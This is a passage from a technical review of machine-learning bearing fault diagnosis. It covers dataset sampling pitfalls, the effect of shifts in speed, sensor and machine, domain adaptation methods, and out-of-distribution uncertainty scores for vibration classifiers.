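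Using spectra instead of raw signals does not help, because every peak moves to a quarter of its former bin number. The network that used spectra scored 0.175 in this scenario, lower than the 0.242 scored by the network that used raw signals.

A higher sampling rate increases the number of samples in both the ringing and the gap between impacts, whereas a slower shaft lengthens only the gap. The network's input from the 48 kHz recordings therefore resembles that from a machine that turns at a quarter of the speed and whose metal rings at a quarter of the frequency.

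The best classical model's score of 0.233 may mean that it gave almost the same answer every time. On three equally common classes, a classifier that always gives one answer has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1 for that class. Its F1 is 0.5 for that class and 0 for the other two, which makes the macro-F1 0.17. The 48 kHz classes are not equally common, though. The university's list has 28 outer-race recordings, 12 inner-race and 12 ball. If the recordings are about equally long, always answering "outer race" gives

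$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.538 \times 1}{0.538 + 1} = 0.70, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{0.70 + 0 + 0}{3} \approx 0.233$$

The four classical models scored between 0.226 and 0.233, so they probably labelled nearly every window as an outer-race fault. Their accuracy would then have been about 54%, which could be mistaken for partial success.

Engineers can avoid most of this failure by filtering out everything above 6 kHz and keeping every fourth sample. Knap and colleagues deliberately skipped this step, so their score measures performance without it.

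The need to resample is easy to miss because the university's description of the rig mentions 48 kHz only for drive-end faults. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues worked out from the file lengths that the healthy recordings are also at 48 kHz. Without resampling, their 1,024-sample windows would have covered 21 milliseconds of a healthy bearing and 85 milliseconds of a faulty one, so a classifier could have recognised healthy bearings by the sampling rate alone. They resampled the healthy recordings to prevent this.

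They also found a worse mistake in an earlier version of their own work. Its "ball" class contained an inner-race fault sampled at 12 kHz, and its "inner race" class contained the same fault sampled at 48 kHz. The error had remained after several rounds of correction.

The healthy recordings may also have inflated the benchmark's perfect score on load shift. Knap and colleagues included them in that scenario without resampling, so a network could have identified the healthy class by its sampling rate. The three fault classes were all sampled at 12 kHz, so sampling rate could not distinguish them from one another, but the network had already trained on the same bearings.

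### Two different answers on Paderborn operating conditions

The best operating-condition score, 0.537, seems to conflict with the condition-wise Paderborn test by Vieira and colleagues, which had an average AUROC between 0.87 and 0.92. In both tests, the same bearings appeared in training and testing.

The biggest difference is probably which condition each study held out. Knap and colleagues always tested at 900 rpm after training at 1,500 rpm. Vieira and colleagues ran 20 splits, each holding out one of the four conditions, three of which are at 1,500 rpm.

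The spread of their results fits this explanation. If a quarter of the splits held out 900 rpm and all had the same low score, while the rest all had the same high score, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$ times the gap between the two scores. With envelope spectra, the mean was 0.88 and the standard deviation 0.185, which implies scores of about 0.98 at the other conditions and 0.56 at 900 rpm. The same calculation gives 0.72 at 900 rpm for ordinary spectra and 0.62 for raw signals. These scores are inferred from means and standard deviations, and differences in the training recordings between splits may account for some of the spread.

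*A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar pattern from tests that held out one operating condition at a time on several datasets. On the dataset whose coded conditions match Paderborn's, accuracy was 65% for the held-out condition that appears to be 900 rpm, and 94% and 89% for two conditions at the other speed. Nagaswetha and Pathak's neural operator also failed only when the speed changed.

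The metrics differ as well. A shift that lowers all the scores but keeps their order can reduce macro-F1 but not AUROC.

Knap and colleagues also set a harder task. Their classifier had to choose among four classes, including damage on both rings, which Vieira and colleagues left out. Their windows were also shorter, at 8,192 samples, or 128 milliseconds. Each window holds about six outer-race impacts at 900 rpm, compared with 46 in the other study's one-second windows. Its frequency bins are 7.8 Hz wide, so the inner-race peak at 900 rpm and the outer-race peak at 1,500 rpm are less than a third of a bin apart. No experiment has separated the effects of speed, metric and task, so their relative sizes are unknown.

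### New sensor positions and new machines

The benchmark uses two datasets and one fixed target per scenario, so its operating-condition score, for example, applies only to a drop to 900 rpm. Knap and colleagues list sensor ageing, changing background noise, missing channels and slow drift as conditions still to add. They also did not test a new sensor position or a new machine.

The CWRU data isolate the effect of sensor position, because accelerometers at the drive end and the fan end recorded the same faults at the same time. The impacts are identical, and only their path to the sensor differs. *Dynamic MAML with Efficient Multi-Scale Attention for Cross-Load Few-Shot Bearing Fault Diagnosis* attributes the resulting shift to different propagation paths, attenuation and noise levels. *Cross-sensor domain adaptation multi-point monitoring network for mechanical fault diagnosis* adds the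 sensor on the motor's base and tests transfer in both directions between every pair of positions. Both studies let the network use some readings from the new position, so neither shows how well a classifier performs without them.

The cleanest test of sensor position would be to move one sensor and change nothing else. *A Physics-Guided Dual-Sensor Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis in PMDC Motor Drives* describes such an experiment with a gearbox accelerometer, a healthy bearing and one with an outer-race fault. But it has only one recording per combination of bearing and position, too few to separate the effect of the move from ordinary variation between recordings.

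The clearest numbers come from *VeV* (2026), which tested classifiers that recognise activities in a crate from its vibration. Moving the sensor within the same crate cut accuracy to 25–49%. In a new crate with the sensor at the corresponding position, most models scored 8–33%, though one large model scored 73%. These results show how much a classifier can depend on the path between source and sensor, although the figures do not carry over directly to bearings.

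A new machine changes that path along with almost everything else. Zou and colleagues list the bearing model and size, the sensor and its mounting, and the background noise, as well as speed and load. Their model, built around a three-billion-parameter language model, receives the bearing's geometry, fault frequencies, speed and load as well as the signal. When they pooled ten bearing datasets and split the samples at random, it was 99.4% accurate. When they held out one dataset at a time, accuracy on the held-out dataset was between 20% and 48% for nine datasets and 63% for the tenth. Random guessing among the model's five classes would be 20% accurate.

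Zou and colleagues suggest that the tenth dataset was easier because its shaft speed and bearing type also occur in the training data. They find the results more encouraging on the simpler task of separating healthy from faulty bearings, where accuracy on the dataset left out of training ranged from 63% to 91% and averaged 73%. However, 71% of the samples in their pooled test set are faulty, so always answering "faulty" would score 71% there. The proportions differ between datasets, so the comparison is rough, but the model may have learned little about bearing health that carries over to a new machine.

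Resampling does not remove the differences between test rigs. In *FreqCondNorm*, Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng (2026) resampled their vibration data to 25.6 kHz and also gave the network the original sampling rate. On datasets left out of training, accuracy was 24.7% for CWRU and 82.1% for the MFPT bearing dataset. The MFPT result covers 117 samples, and Zou and colleagues' model scored 48% on the same dataset, though the two tasks may have had different classes.

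One reason may be that a 12 kHz recording converted to 25.6 kHz still contains nothing above 6 kHz, so a network can identify which dataset it came from. The dataset can also indicate the likely fault. *YOTOnet* (2026) trains on five datasets converted in this way and separates only inner-race from outer-race faults. Outer-race faults make up 68% of the samples in its CWRU data, while inner-race faults make up 74% in its data from Xi'an Jiaotong University. A network could therefore classify about 70% of the samples in these two datasets correctly by identifying the rig, but this would not help it on a new machine.

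Some studies report far better transfer. *AttenResNet18* gives accuracies of 98.8% to 100% on six transfers from one machine to another. But transfer methods often train on unlabelled readings from the new machine, whereas Zou and colleagues trained their model without any data from the held-out dataset.

A few labelled readings from the new machine can also raise accuracy sharply. Zou and colleagues trained their model further on five samples of each class under each of up to three operating conditions, and its accuracy on the Xi'an Jiaotong data rose from 20% to 96%. They chose these samples by class and condition, not by bearing, and tested on the rest of the same dataset, so the same bearings probably appeared in both the extra training and the test. The gain was small on two datasets with many operating conditions, where the extra samples covered only a few of them.

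## Making classifiers less sensitive to shift

A few labelled fault readings from a new machine can restore much of a classifier's accuracy, but plants seldom have any. Most methods for handling shift therefore use data that is easier to get, such as the shaft speed, more varied training data or unlabelled recordings from the new condition.

### Correcting for shaft speed

A recorder normally samples vibration at equal time intervals. Order tracking interpolates between those samples to get values at equal steps of shaft angle. The spectrum of the resampled signal is then in cycles per shaft turn, called orders, instead of cycles per second.

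Nagaswetha and Pathak took 128 samples per turn and 15 turns per window, so a window lasts 0.6 seconds at 1,500 rpm and one second at 900 rpm. The table shows how this sampling affects fault signals from the Paderborn bearing, assuming the surrounding metal rings at 4 kHz.

| | 1,500 rpm | 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|
| Outer-race peak, Hz | 76.4 | 45.8 |
| Outer-race peak, orders | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Inner-race peak, Hz | 123.6 | 74.2 |
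| Inner-race peak, orders | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Ringing, Hz | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Ringing, orders | 160 | 267 |

Order tracking lines up the fault peaks across speeds, so the inner-race peak at 900 rpm no longer lies beside the outer-race peak at 1,500 rpm. On a raw signal, however, it also introduces a new shift. The ringing stayed at the same frequency in hertz, but after order tracking its position changes with speed.

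Nagaswetha and Pathak avoided most of this problem by isolating the 2–6 kHz band and computing the envelope before resampling, but some of it remains. If the ringing dies away in one millisecond, the shaft turns 9° in that time at 1,500 rpm but only 5.4° at 900 rpm. Each impact therefore looks narrower after resampling at the lower speed, which strengthens the higher multiples of the fault frequency relative to the first.

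At 900 rpm, order tracking helped the neural operator but with many false alarms, and it barely helped the convolutional network. When only the torque or the radial force changed, there was no speed change to correct, and order tracking changed the operator's accuracy by at most 0.01.

The method needs an accurate speed. The Paderborn speeds were constant and known, but many machines would need a tachometer. Latil, Houé Ngouna and colleagues (2025), in *Vibration-based Data-driven Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machines Operating Under Varying Working Conditions*, point out that the extra hardware cancels one of the main attractions of vibration monitoring, its low cost. Some methods estimate the speed from the vibration, for instance by following one strong harmonic as its frequency rises and falls. These estimates are hard to make robust, and their errors are hard to detect without a tachometer.

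Changes in vibration strength are harder to correct than changes in the position of frequency peaks. One approach divides the signal by its slowly varying envelope, but the envelope also contains information about the fault. Another relies on the assumption that amplitude grows with the square of the speed, which would make vibration at 900 rpm 0.36 times as strong as at 1,500 rpm. This assumption can fail when there is a resonance.

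Wheat and colleagues learn the effect of speed from data instead. Their method, which reached 94% on unseen bearings at unseen speeds, starts by tying the window length to the shaft:

$$N = \text{round}\left(\frac{f_s\, d}{f_r}\right)$$

Here $f_s$ is the sampling rate, $f_r$ is the shaft speed in turns per second, and $d$ is the number of turns per window, which they set to 4. At 48,000 samples per second, a window has 5,760 samples at 2,000 rpm and 2,880 at 4,000 rpm. The fourth frequency bin corresponds to the shaft speed in both cases, so the harmonics fall in the same bins without resampling.

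They then fit a curve to each bin of the envelope spectrum, using healthy recordings made at various speeds and loads $T$. The corrected value is

$$\hat{h} = h - \left(a_1 f_r + a_2 T + a_3 f_r^2 + a_4 f_r T + a_5 T^2\right)$$

After this step, healthy readings from different conditions should look alike. The same correction is applied to every reading, because nobody knows in advance whether a new bearing is healthy. Training the correction requires only healthy data, but the classifier that follows, which compares a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training set, still needs faulty examples.

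The 94% accuracy came from using both accelerometers. With only the one on the motor, accuracy was 89%, and with only the one under the test bench, it was 63%. The method also assumes a steady speed, no nearby resonance, and a speed and load within the range of the training data.

A simpler way to use the speed is to calculate the fault frequencies from it and give the classifier the height of the envelope spectrum at each one. Vieira and colleagues did this for their random forest. On unseen bearings, the forest performed better than their network on CWRU but worse on Paderborn.

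### More varied training data

Adding bearings to the training set is the most direct way to make it more varied, and doing so raised the scores in Vieira and colleagues' Ottawa experiment. When no more bearings are available, researchers often use augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing recordings.

The simplest alteration multiplies a window by a random factor, so that a network cannot rely on the exact strength of the vibration. This suits changes in load, but it also discards any information about fault size that the strength contained.

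Stretching a recording in time imitates a slower shaft. Latil and colleagues cite a study in which this markedly improved the diagnosis of shaft cracks at new speeds. Stretching a 1,500 rpm bearing recording by a factor of 5/3 moves the outer-race peak from 76 to 46 Hz, as a real slowdown to 900 rpm would, but it also lowers the ringing frequency from 4 to 2.4 kHz, which a real slowdown would not. Stretching the envelope instead of the raw recording would be safer.

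Mixup, another common technique, averages two training examples and their labels. *Self-adaptive fault diagnosis for unseen working conditions based on digital twins* (Saman Azari, Santini and colleagues, 2025) extends it to several operating conditions, blending them with random weights that add up to 1. The blends vary the training data but don't reproduce the conditions in between. An equal mix of outer-race fault spectra at 1,500 and 900 rpm has two half-height peaks, at 76 and 46 Hz, whereas a real bearing at 1,200 rpm has one peak at 61 Hz.

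Domain generalization means training a classifier on several real conditions in the hope that it will work on a condition absent from the training data. The simplest version pools the data. Other versions add a penalty when the network's internal features differ between training conditions, which should leave only features that do not depend on the condition.

Two training speeds may be too few for a network to learn that peak frequencies scale with shaft speed, because it can memorise a separate set of peaks for each speed. The Jiangnan classifiers failed even at a speed between their two training speeds. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions*, a 2025 gearbox study, similarly warns that when speed or load strongly affects the fault features, domain generalization may lead a network to learn the conditions themselves.

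Zhao, Zio and Shen (2024) made the broadest comparison, in *Domain generalization for cross-domain fault diagnosis*, using eight public datasets and two of their own. Zhao's accompanying code, *Domain generalization fault diagnosis benchmark*, contains eight methods: plain training on pooled data, three that match features between the training conditions, and four from earlier work on machine faults. The CWRU tasks train on three motor loads and test on the fourth. Other, much harder tasks train on three datasets and test on a fourth from another machine. According to Latil and colleagues, the benchmark showed that even the best methods struggle when the working conditions change significantly.

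Good scores on the CWRU part would be weak evidence of performance on new bearings, because holding out a load splits the data by operating condition, not by bearing. Recent work still uses such splits. *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Generalization Fault Diagnosis* (2026) trains on three operating conditions, only one of them labelled, and tests on the fourth.

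*FSN* (2024) uses the order of the CWRU loads as extra information. It learns how features change between neighbouring loads and uses that change to move readings from an unseen load towards a known one. This suits CWRU unusually well because the motor slows by a similar amount at each load step (25, 22 and 20 rpm). FSN beat the methods it was compared with on CWRU, again with the data split by load.

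### Matching source and target

Domain adaptation goes a step further and uses recordings from the target condition itself, without labels. Its theoretical basis is an upper limit on the error of a classifier $h$ in the target:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The first term is the classifier's error on the source. The second measures how easily a classifier of the same type could tell source readings from target readings. The third, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier of that type could reach. Adaptation methods are designed to make the second term small while keeping the first small, and they usually rely on $\lambda$ being negligible.

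Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one way to measure the gap. It passes every reading through a function $\phi$, averages the results separately for source and target, and takes the squared distance between the averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \left\| \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\phi(x_i^s) - \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\phi(x_j^t) \right\|^2$$

With a linear $\phi$, the formula compares only averages. If the source values are −1 and 1 and the target values are 0 and 0, the result is zero although the two sets are plainly different. A Gaussian kernel corresponds to a $\phi$ that captures the whole shape of the distribution. It replaces the formula with average similarities between pairs of readings, where the similarity of $a$ and $b$ is $e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2}$:

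$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x^s, x^{s\prime})} + \overline{k(x^t, x^{t\prime})} - 2\,\overline{k(x^s, x^t)}$$

For the same four values and $\sigma = 1$, this gives 0.57 + 1 − 1.21, or about 0.35. Training minimises the network's classification error on the labelled source data plus a multiple of the MMD between its source and target features. The network can learn any features that keep both small.

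Tong, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Bearing fault diagnosis based on domain adaptation using transferable features*, also match each class separately. The target data have no labels, so they predict them with the current classifier, match the predicted classes with the labeled source classes, retrain, and repeat. Wrong predictions in the first round can reinforce themselves.

Adversarial training replaces the fixed formula with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell source features from target features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial adaptive 1-D convolutional neural networks for bearing fault diagnosis*, proceed as follows:

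1. They train a feature extractor $M_S$ and a classifier on labelled source spectra.
2. They copy $M_S$ to make a second extractor, $M_T$, for target readings.
3. They train the discriminator $D$ to output a high number for source features and a low one for target features, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_i \log D(M_S(x_i^s)) + \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_j \log\left(1 - D(M_T(x_j^t))\right)$$

4. They hold $D$ fixed and adjust the later layers of $M_T$ to raise $D$'s output on target readings.
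5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, ideally until $D$ can do no better than guess, and then pass target readings through $M_T$ to the original classifier.

### The early results on CWRU

Early tests of these methods on bearings gave near-perfect scores. In *Bearing fault diagnosis under varying working condition based on domain adaptation* (2017), Zhang, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the source and target spectra and rotated one set towards the other. A standard classifier trained on the rotated data was 100% accurate on all 60 transfers between CWRU loads. Tong and colleagues also reported 100%. The adversarial network averaged 99.21% over six transfers, compared with about 65% to 80% for standard classifiers without adaptation.

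All three studies split the data by load, so the same bearings appeared in source and target. The target data also contained every class in equal numbers. In the adversarial study, each class had 800 windows of 4,096 samples. If the windows for a class came from one ten-second recording, each sample appeared in about 27 of them.

Even so, matching can correct a particular kind of error. Before adaptation, the adversarial study's network correctly classified only 1.13% of the 7-mil inner-race windows when the load rose from 2 to 3 horsepower, which lowered the speed by just 20 rpm. It labelled most of them as 14-mil inner-race faults. After adaptation, it classified all the 7-mil windows correctly.

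On a second rig, where speed varied more, from 960 to 1,320 rpm, the 2017 method still outperformed unadapted classifiers but no longer reached 100% accuracy. The unadapted classifiers did worse as the gap between training and test speeds widened.

### Adaptation tested on unseen bearings

Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026) ran a much stricter test. For each class, they trained on two Paderborn bearings and tested on a third, rotating which bearing was held out. The source speed was 1,500 rpm and the target speed was 900 rpm.

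| Method at 900 rpm | Neural operator | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, spectrum in Hz | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| No adaptation, order tracking | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian MMD, spectrum in Hz | 0.71 | No gain |
| Gaussian MMD, order tracking | 0.95 | 0.33 or lower |
| Trained on labelled target data, order tracking | 0.97 | 0.75 |

With order tracking, adding MMD improved the neural operator in all nine runs and removed most of the remaining false alarms. Recall rose to 1.00 for healthy bearings, 0.97 for outer-race faults and 0.88 for inner-race faults.

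Once MMD is in use, order tracking mainly makes the results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 0.33 to 0.06. It gave the better score in only four of the nine runs, so the case for it is less clear-cut than the scores of 0.95 with it against 0.71 without suggest. Without order tracking, the adapted operator sometimes scored 1.00 and sometimes failed badly.

The same MMD loss did not help the convolutional network, and made it worse with order tracking. This may be partly because Nagaswetha and Pathak tuned the strength of the matching penalty on the operator and reused it for the convolutional network. But even without adaptation, none of the 27 versions of the convolutional network they tried scored above 0.44 at the new speed. A matching method that works with one network may therefore fail with another.

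One of the three rounds used only machined damage for training and damage grown in life tests for testing. The adapted operator scored 0.98 in that round, far above the 75% that Lessmeier and colleagues' vote reached in 2016 after training on machined damage. But the round had only one healthy and two damaged test bearings, too few to establish whether machined damage is an adequate substitute for damage grown in life tests.

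The approach also did not solve every kind of shift. Nagaswetha and Pathak tested on CWRU fault diameters that were absent from training. Even a network trained on labelled data from the target load failed on some of these sizes, so matching the loads could not have helped with them.

### When the target data are mostly healthy

The unlabelled 900 rpm recordings in that study came from the training bearings, including the damaged ones. The 0.95 therefore depends on having fault recordings at the new speed, even unlabelled ones. A running plant rarely has such recordings. Saman Azari and colleagues observe that normally only healthy data are available for training under new working conditions.

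Matching can then make predictions worse. Suppose a network turns each reading into one number, which averages 0 for healthy source readings and 4 for faulty ones, and the classifier reports a fault above 2. The source has four equally common classes, three of them faulty, so its overall average is 3. At the new condition, the plant collects only healthy readings, which average 1. The unadapted classifier classifies them correctly.

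The linear MMD between source and target is now (3 − 1)², or 4. Adding 2 to every target reading reduces it to 0, a perfect match by this measure. But it also moves all the healthy readings to 3, where the classifier reports a fault, so every alarm is false.

Matching with a Gaussian kernel or a discriminator would rule out that solution, because the source has no readings around 3, but it would lead to one that is hardly better. If the target features match the source features exactly, the classifier must give each diagnosis at the same rate in both. If 9,900 of 10,000 plant readings are healthy, the classifier would call only 2,500 of the 10,000 healthy, so at least 7,400 healthy readings would set off an alarm. Real training seldom achieves an exact match, which limits the harm. In terms of the error limit above, matching reduces $d(S,T)$ but makes $\lambda$ large.

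Laboratory tests with balanced targets cannot reveal this problem, because source and target contain the same mix of classes. Other mismatches can also make adaptation reduce accuracy. *Overcoming Negative Transfer by Online Selection* (2024) reports that under severe shifts the usual methods sometimes do worse than no adaptation, and attributes this to source samples that lie too far from the target.

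One remedy, partial domain adaptation, gives less weight to source classes that seem to be missing from the target. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning and Partial Transfer Learning for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2024) applies it to simulated source data and a target in which healthy readings dominate. In the example above, the method would ideally subtract 1 from each target reading, which would match healthy target readings with healthy source readings and cause no false alarms.

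Whether the classifier would still catch faults depends on how the new condition changes the faulty readings. If it raises them by the same amount, from 4 to 5, the correction puts them back at 4. But suppose the new machine is noisier and also turns more slowly, so that healthy readings rise to 1 while faulty ones fall to 2.5. The correction then lowers the faulty readings to 1.5, below the threshold, and the classifier misses every fault, though it would have caught them all without the correction.

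Standard partial adaptation assumes that classes missing from the target data during training stay missing, so it is not tested on them. *Missing-Class-Robust Domain Adaptation by Unilateral Alignment for Fault Diagnosis* (2020) drops that assumption and includes the missing classes in the final test. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) deals with the extreme case, in which the target supplies no fault data at all but the detector must later recognise faults.

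Wheat and colleagues' correction carries the same risk, since it applies a formula fitted to healthy bearings to faulty ones. Its advantage is that the healthy recordings cover many speeds and loads instead of one. In their test it detected all three faulty bearings, but each had artificial damage in two places, so the test does not show how well the correction would work on a bearing with a single small pit.

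## How out-of-distribution detectors score a vibration reading

No correction or matching method handles every shift, so plant operators also need a warning when a particular diagnosis may be wrong. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each reading a score, which should be higher the less the reading resembles the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the reading, and someone should check the diagnosis before acting on it.

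### Why class probabilities are a poor guide

The score that takes the least extra computation is the highest class probability, which the classifier already produces. A low value, such as 0.4, suggests that the prediction is doubtful. But a high value can mislead, because softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes and depend only on the differences between the raw class scores. Raw scores of (5, 3, 3) and (−3, −5, −5) both give a top probability of 0.79, although the second input matches no class well.

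A stronger signal can also raise the classifier's confidence without adding any information about the type of fault. Raw scores of (2, 1, 0) give a top probability of 0.67. If a stronger vibration doubles the scores to (4, 2, 0), the top probability rises to 0.87.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that most common networks make confident predictions on inputs far from their training data. ReLU is a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the raw scores are a linear function of the input. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the raw scores keep growing and the top probability approaches 1. This holds for almost any starting input, including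 one unrelated to bearings.

The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Scaling every window to the same variance, as Nagaswetha and Pathak did, removes the effect because a recording and a copy ten times as strong become the same input. But it also discards the vibration level, which may be the clearest sign that something has changed. Scaling with fixed statistics from the training set does not remove the effect, because a louder reading stays louder. In *A Preprocessing and Modeling Approach for Gearbox Pitting Severity Prediction*, Vaerenberg, Marx and colleagues tried one such method, which subtracts the training mean at each frequency and divides by the training standard deviation.

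Limiting the range of input values does not prevent overconfidence either. Zhou, Droguett and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications*, turned windows from an Ottawa dataset with varying speeds into small images with values between −1 and 1. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on these images and then gave it an image of random values in the same range. The network assigned a probability of 1.00 to one of its known classes.

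Softmax confidence still detects unfamiliar inputs better than chance. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, cite AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 for detecting unfamiliar images. They explain that a network's filters respond weakly to patterns they were not trained to find, which tends to leave the raw scores close together and the confidence low. In their experiments, the failures came more from unfamiliar images that the network's last hidden layer represented much like training images than from extreme inputs. A bearing classifier could fail the same way on a pitted ball whose strongest vibration peak lies near the outer-race frequency.

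### Entropy and disagreement between networks

Entropy condenses all the class probabilities into one number. It is 0 if one class has a probability of 1. Its maximum, reached when all classes are equally likely, is the logarithm of the number of classes (1.39 for four classes, using natural logarithms).

The entropy of a single network's output has the same flaw as its top probability, so several methods make $K$ predictions for each reading and compute the entropy of their average:

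$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_c^{(k)}, \qquad H = -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

Suppose four networks classify a reading. Two assign a probability of 1 to an inner-race fault, and two assign a probability of 1 to an outer-race fault. Each network's output has an entropy of 0, but the averaged probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The higher entropy comes from the disagreement between the networks.

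Four networks that each give both faults a probability of 0.5 would produce the same average. Subtracting the average entropy of the single networks separates the two cases:

| | Two certain of inner race, two of outer race | All four undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged probabilities | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of the single networks | 0 | 0.69 |
| Difference (mutual information) | 0.69 | 0 |

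The difference measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and which more training data could reduce. The average entropy of the single networks measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the signal itself, for instance because it is noisy or because two faults look alike. A new type of fault should mainly raise the epistemic part.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, the Paderborn peak near 75 Hz points to a different fault at each speed. The resulting uncertainty is aleatoric for a classifier trained at both speeds that does not receive the shaft speed, but adding the speed to the input removes it. According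 to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and existing estimates of it become nearly useless when the classes overlap substantially.

In *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) applied the three common methods of getting the $K$ predictions to CWRU windows of 512 samples.

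Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. Dropout is a common way to stop a network from memorising its training data, and it switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Dropout sampling keeps doing this when the network is in use, so each pass gives a slightly different prediction for the same reading. Jalayer and colleagues used ten passes per reading. Researchers disagree about whether the spread of these predictions properly measures uncertainty about the model.

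Each weight in a Bayesian neural network is a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with a learned mean and width, instead of a fixed number. Training rewards a good fit to the labels and penalises distributions that move far from an initial assumption about the weights. The software draws a new set of weights for every prediction. Zhou and colleagues drew 100 sets per reading, and their network had almost twice as many parameters as an ordinary one.

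A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks. Jalayer and colleagues used four, with identical designs in one version and two different designs in another. Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles highest for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, because separately trained networks can settle on quite different solutions. Samples from a single network tend to vary around one solution. Each network in an ensemble needs a full training run.

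All three methods can miss a shift when the networks make the same mistake. Four networks trained only at 1,500 rpm may all classify an inner-race fault at 900 rpm as an outer-race fault, and the entropy would then be close to 0.

Whether to use the entropy of the average also depends on how a designer wants to treat ambiguous signals. Zhou and colleagues tested an alternative that finds the gap between the highest and lowest of the $K$ predicted probabilities for each class, then uses the largest gap as the score. In the table above, this score would be 1 for the divided networks and 0 for the undecided ones. It would therefore not flag a signal that fits two faults equally well, whereas the entropy of the average would.

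### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to measure uncertainty in a single pass. Wei (2024), in *Fault Diagnosis of Wind Turbine Gearboxes Based on Transfer Learning*, turns each raw score $z_i$ into an amount of evidence $e^{z_i}$ for class $i$ and adds 1 to each amount:

$$\alpha_i = e^{z_i} + 1, \qquad p_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

The $\alpha$ values define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. It is narrow if there is a lot of evidence and wide if there is little. Wei uses the entropy of the $p_i$ as the uncertainty score.

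The added 1 has the most effect when there is little evidence for any class. The probabilities are then nearly equal, whereas softmax may still strongly favour one class.

| Raw scores | Top probability, softmax | Top probability, evidential |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 3) | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| (−3, −5, −5) | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.87 | 0.84 |

In the last two rows, doubling the raw scores still makes the network much more confident, so the evidential formula does not solve the problem of stronger signals.

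Training on known classes alone also doesn't ensure that the network assigns little evidence to an unfamiliar reading. Wei therefore adds an "unknown" class, with artificial signals as its training examples. Some are the sum of two recordings with different faults, and others are healthy recordings with random spikes added to about a tenth of the samples. This helps only if a real unknown fault resembles these signals more than it resembles a known class.

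Researchers have also questioned whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero as the training data grow, but in the experiments in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), it stayed almost constant while accuracy improved. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, concluded that these methods measure epistemic uncertainty only in relative terms. The scores may still rank readings usefully, but a single value means little on its own.

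### Distance and density in feature space

A detector can measure how far a reading lies from the training data instead of using the network's output. It usually compares features, the numbers in the last hidden layer from which the network computes its raw scores. Training tends to cluster the features of each class together. A reading on the side of the outer-race cluster away from the other classes can get a softmax probability near 1 even when it is far from the cluster.

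The Mahalanobis distance takes the shape of the clusters into account. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the usual procedure, which computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of every class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. The covariance matrix describes how widely the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The score of a reading $x$ with features $\phi(x)$ is its squared distance to the nearest class:

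$$d(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and a class centred on (0, 0). A reading at (2, 0) gets a score of 4/4 = 1, and a reading at (0, 2) gets 4/0.25 = 16. Both are two units from the centre, but the second scores higher because it is displaced in a direction in which the training data vary little.

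The method assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that several image networks break this assumption badly. In those networks, the score depended heavily on the length of the feature vector, so the method scored images with short vectors, such as plain black images, as familiar. Dividing every vector by its length before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 networks. The nearly flat signal of a dead sensor could cause the same problem in a vibration classifier.

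Mahalanobis distance works well on inputs very different from the training data but often fails on similar ones, according to *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). The paper proposes adjusting the distance to each class by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, which discounts variation unrelated to class. In bearing monitoring, a new fault size on a familiar machine is probably one of the harder shifts to detect.

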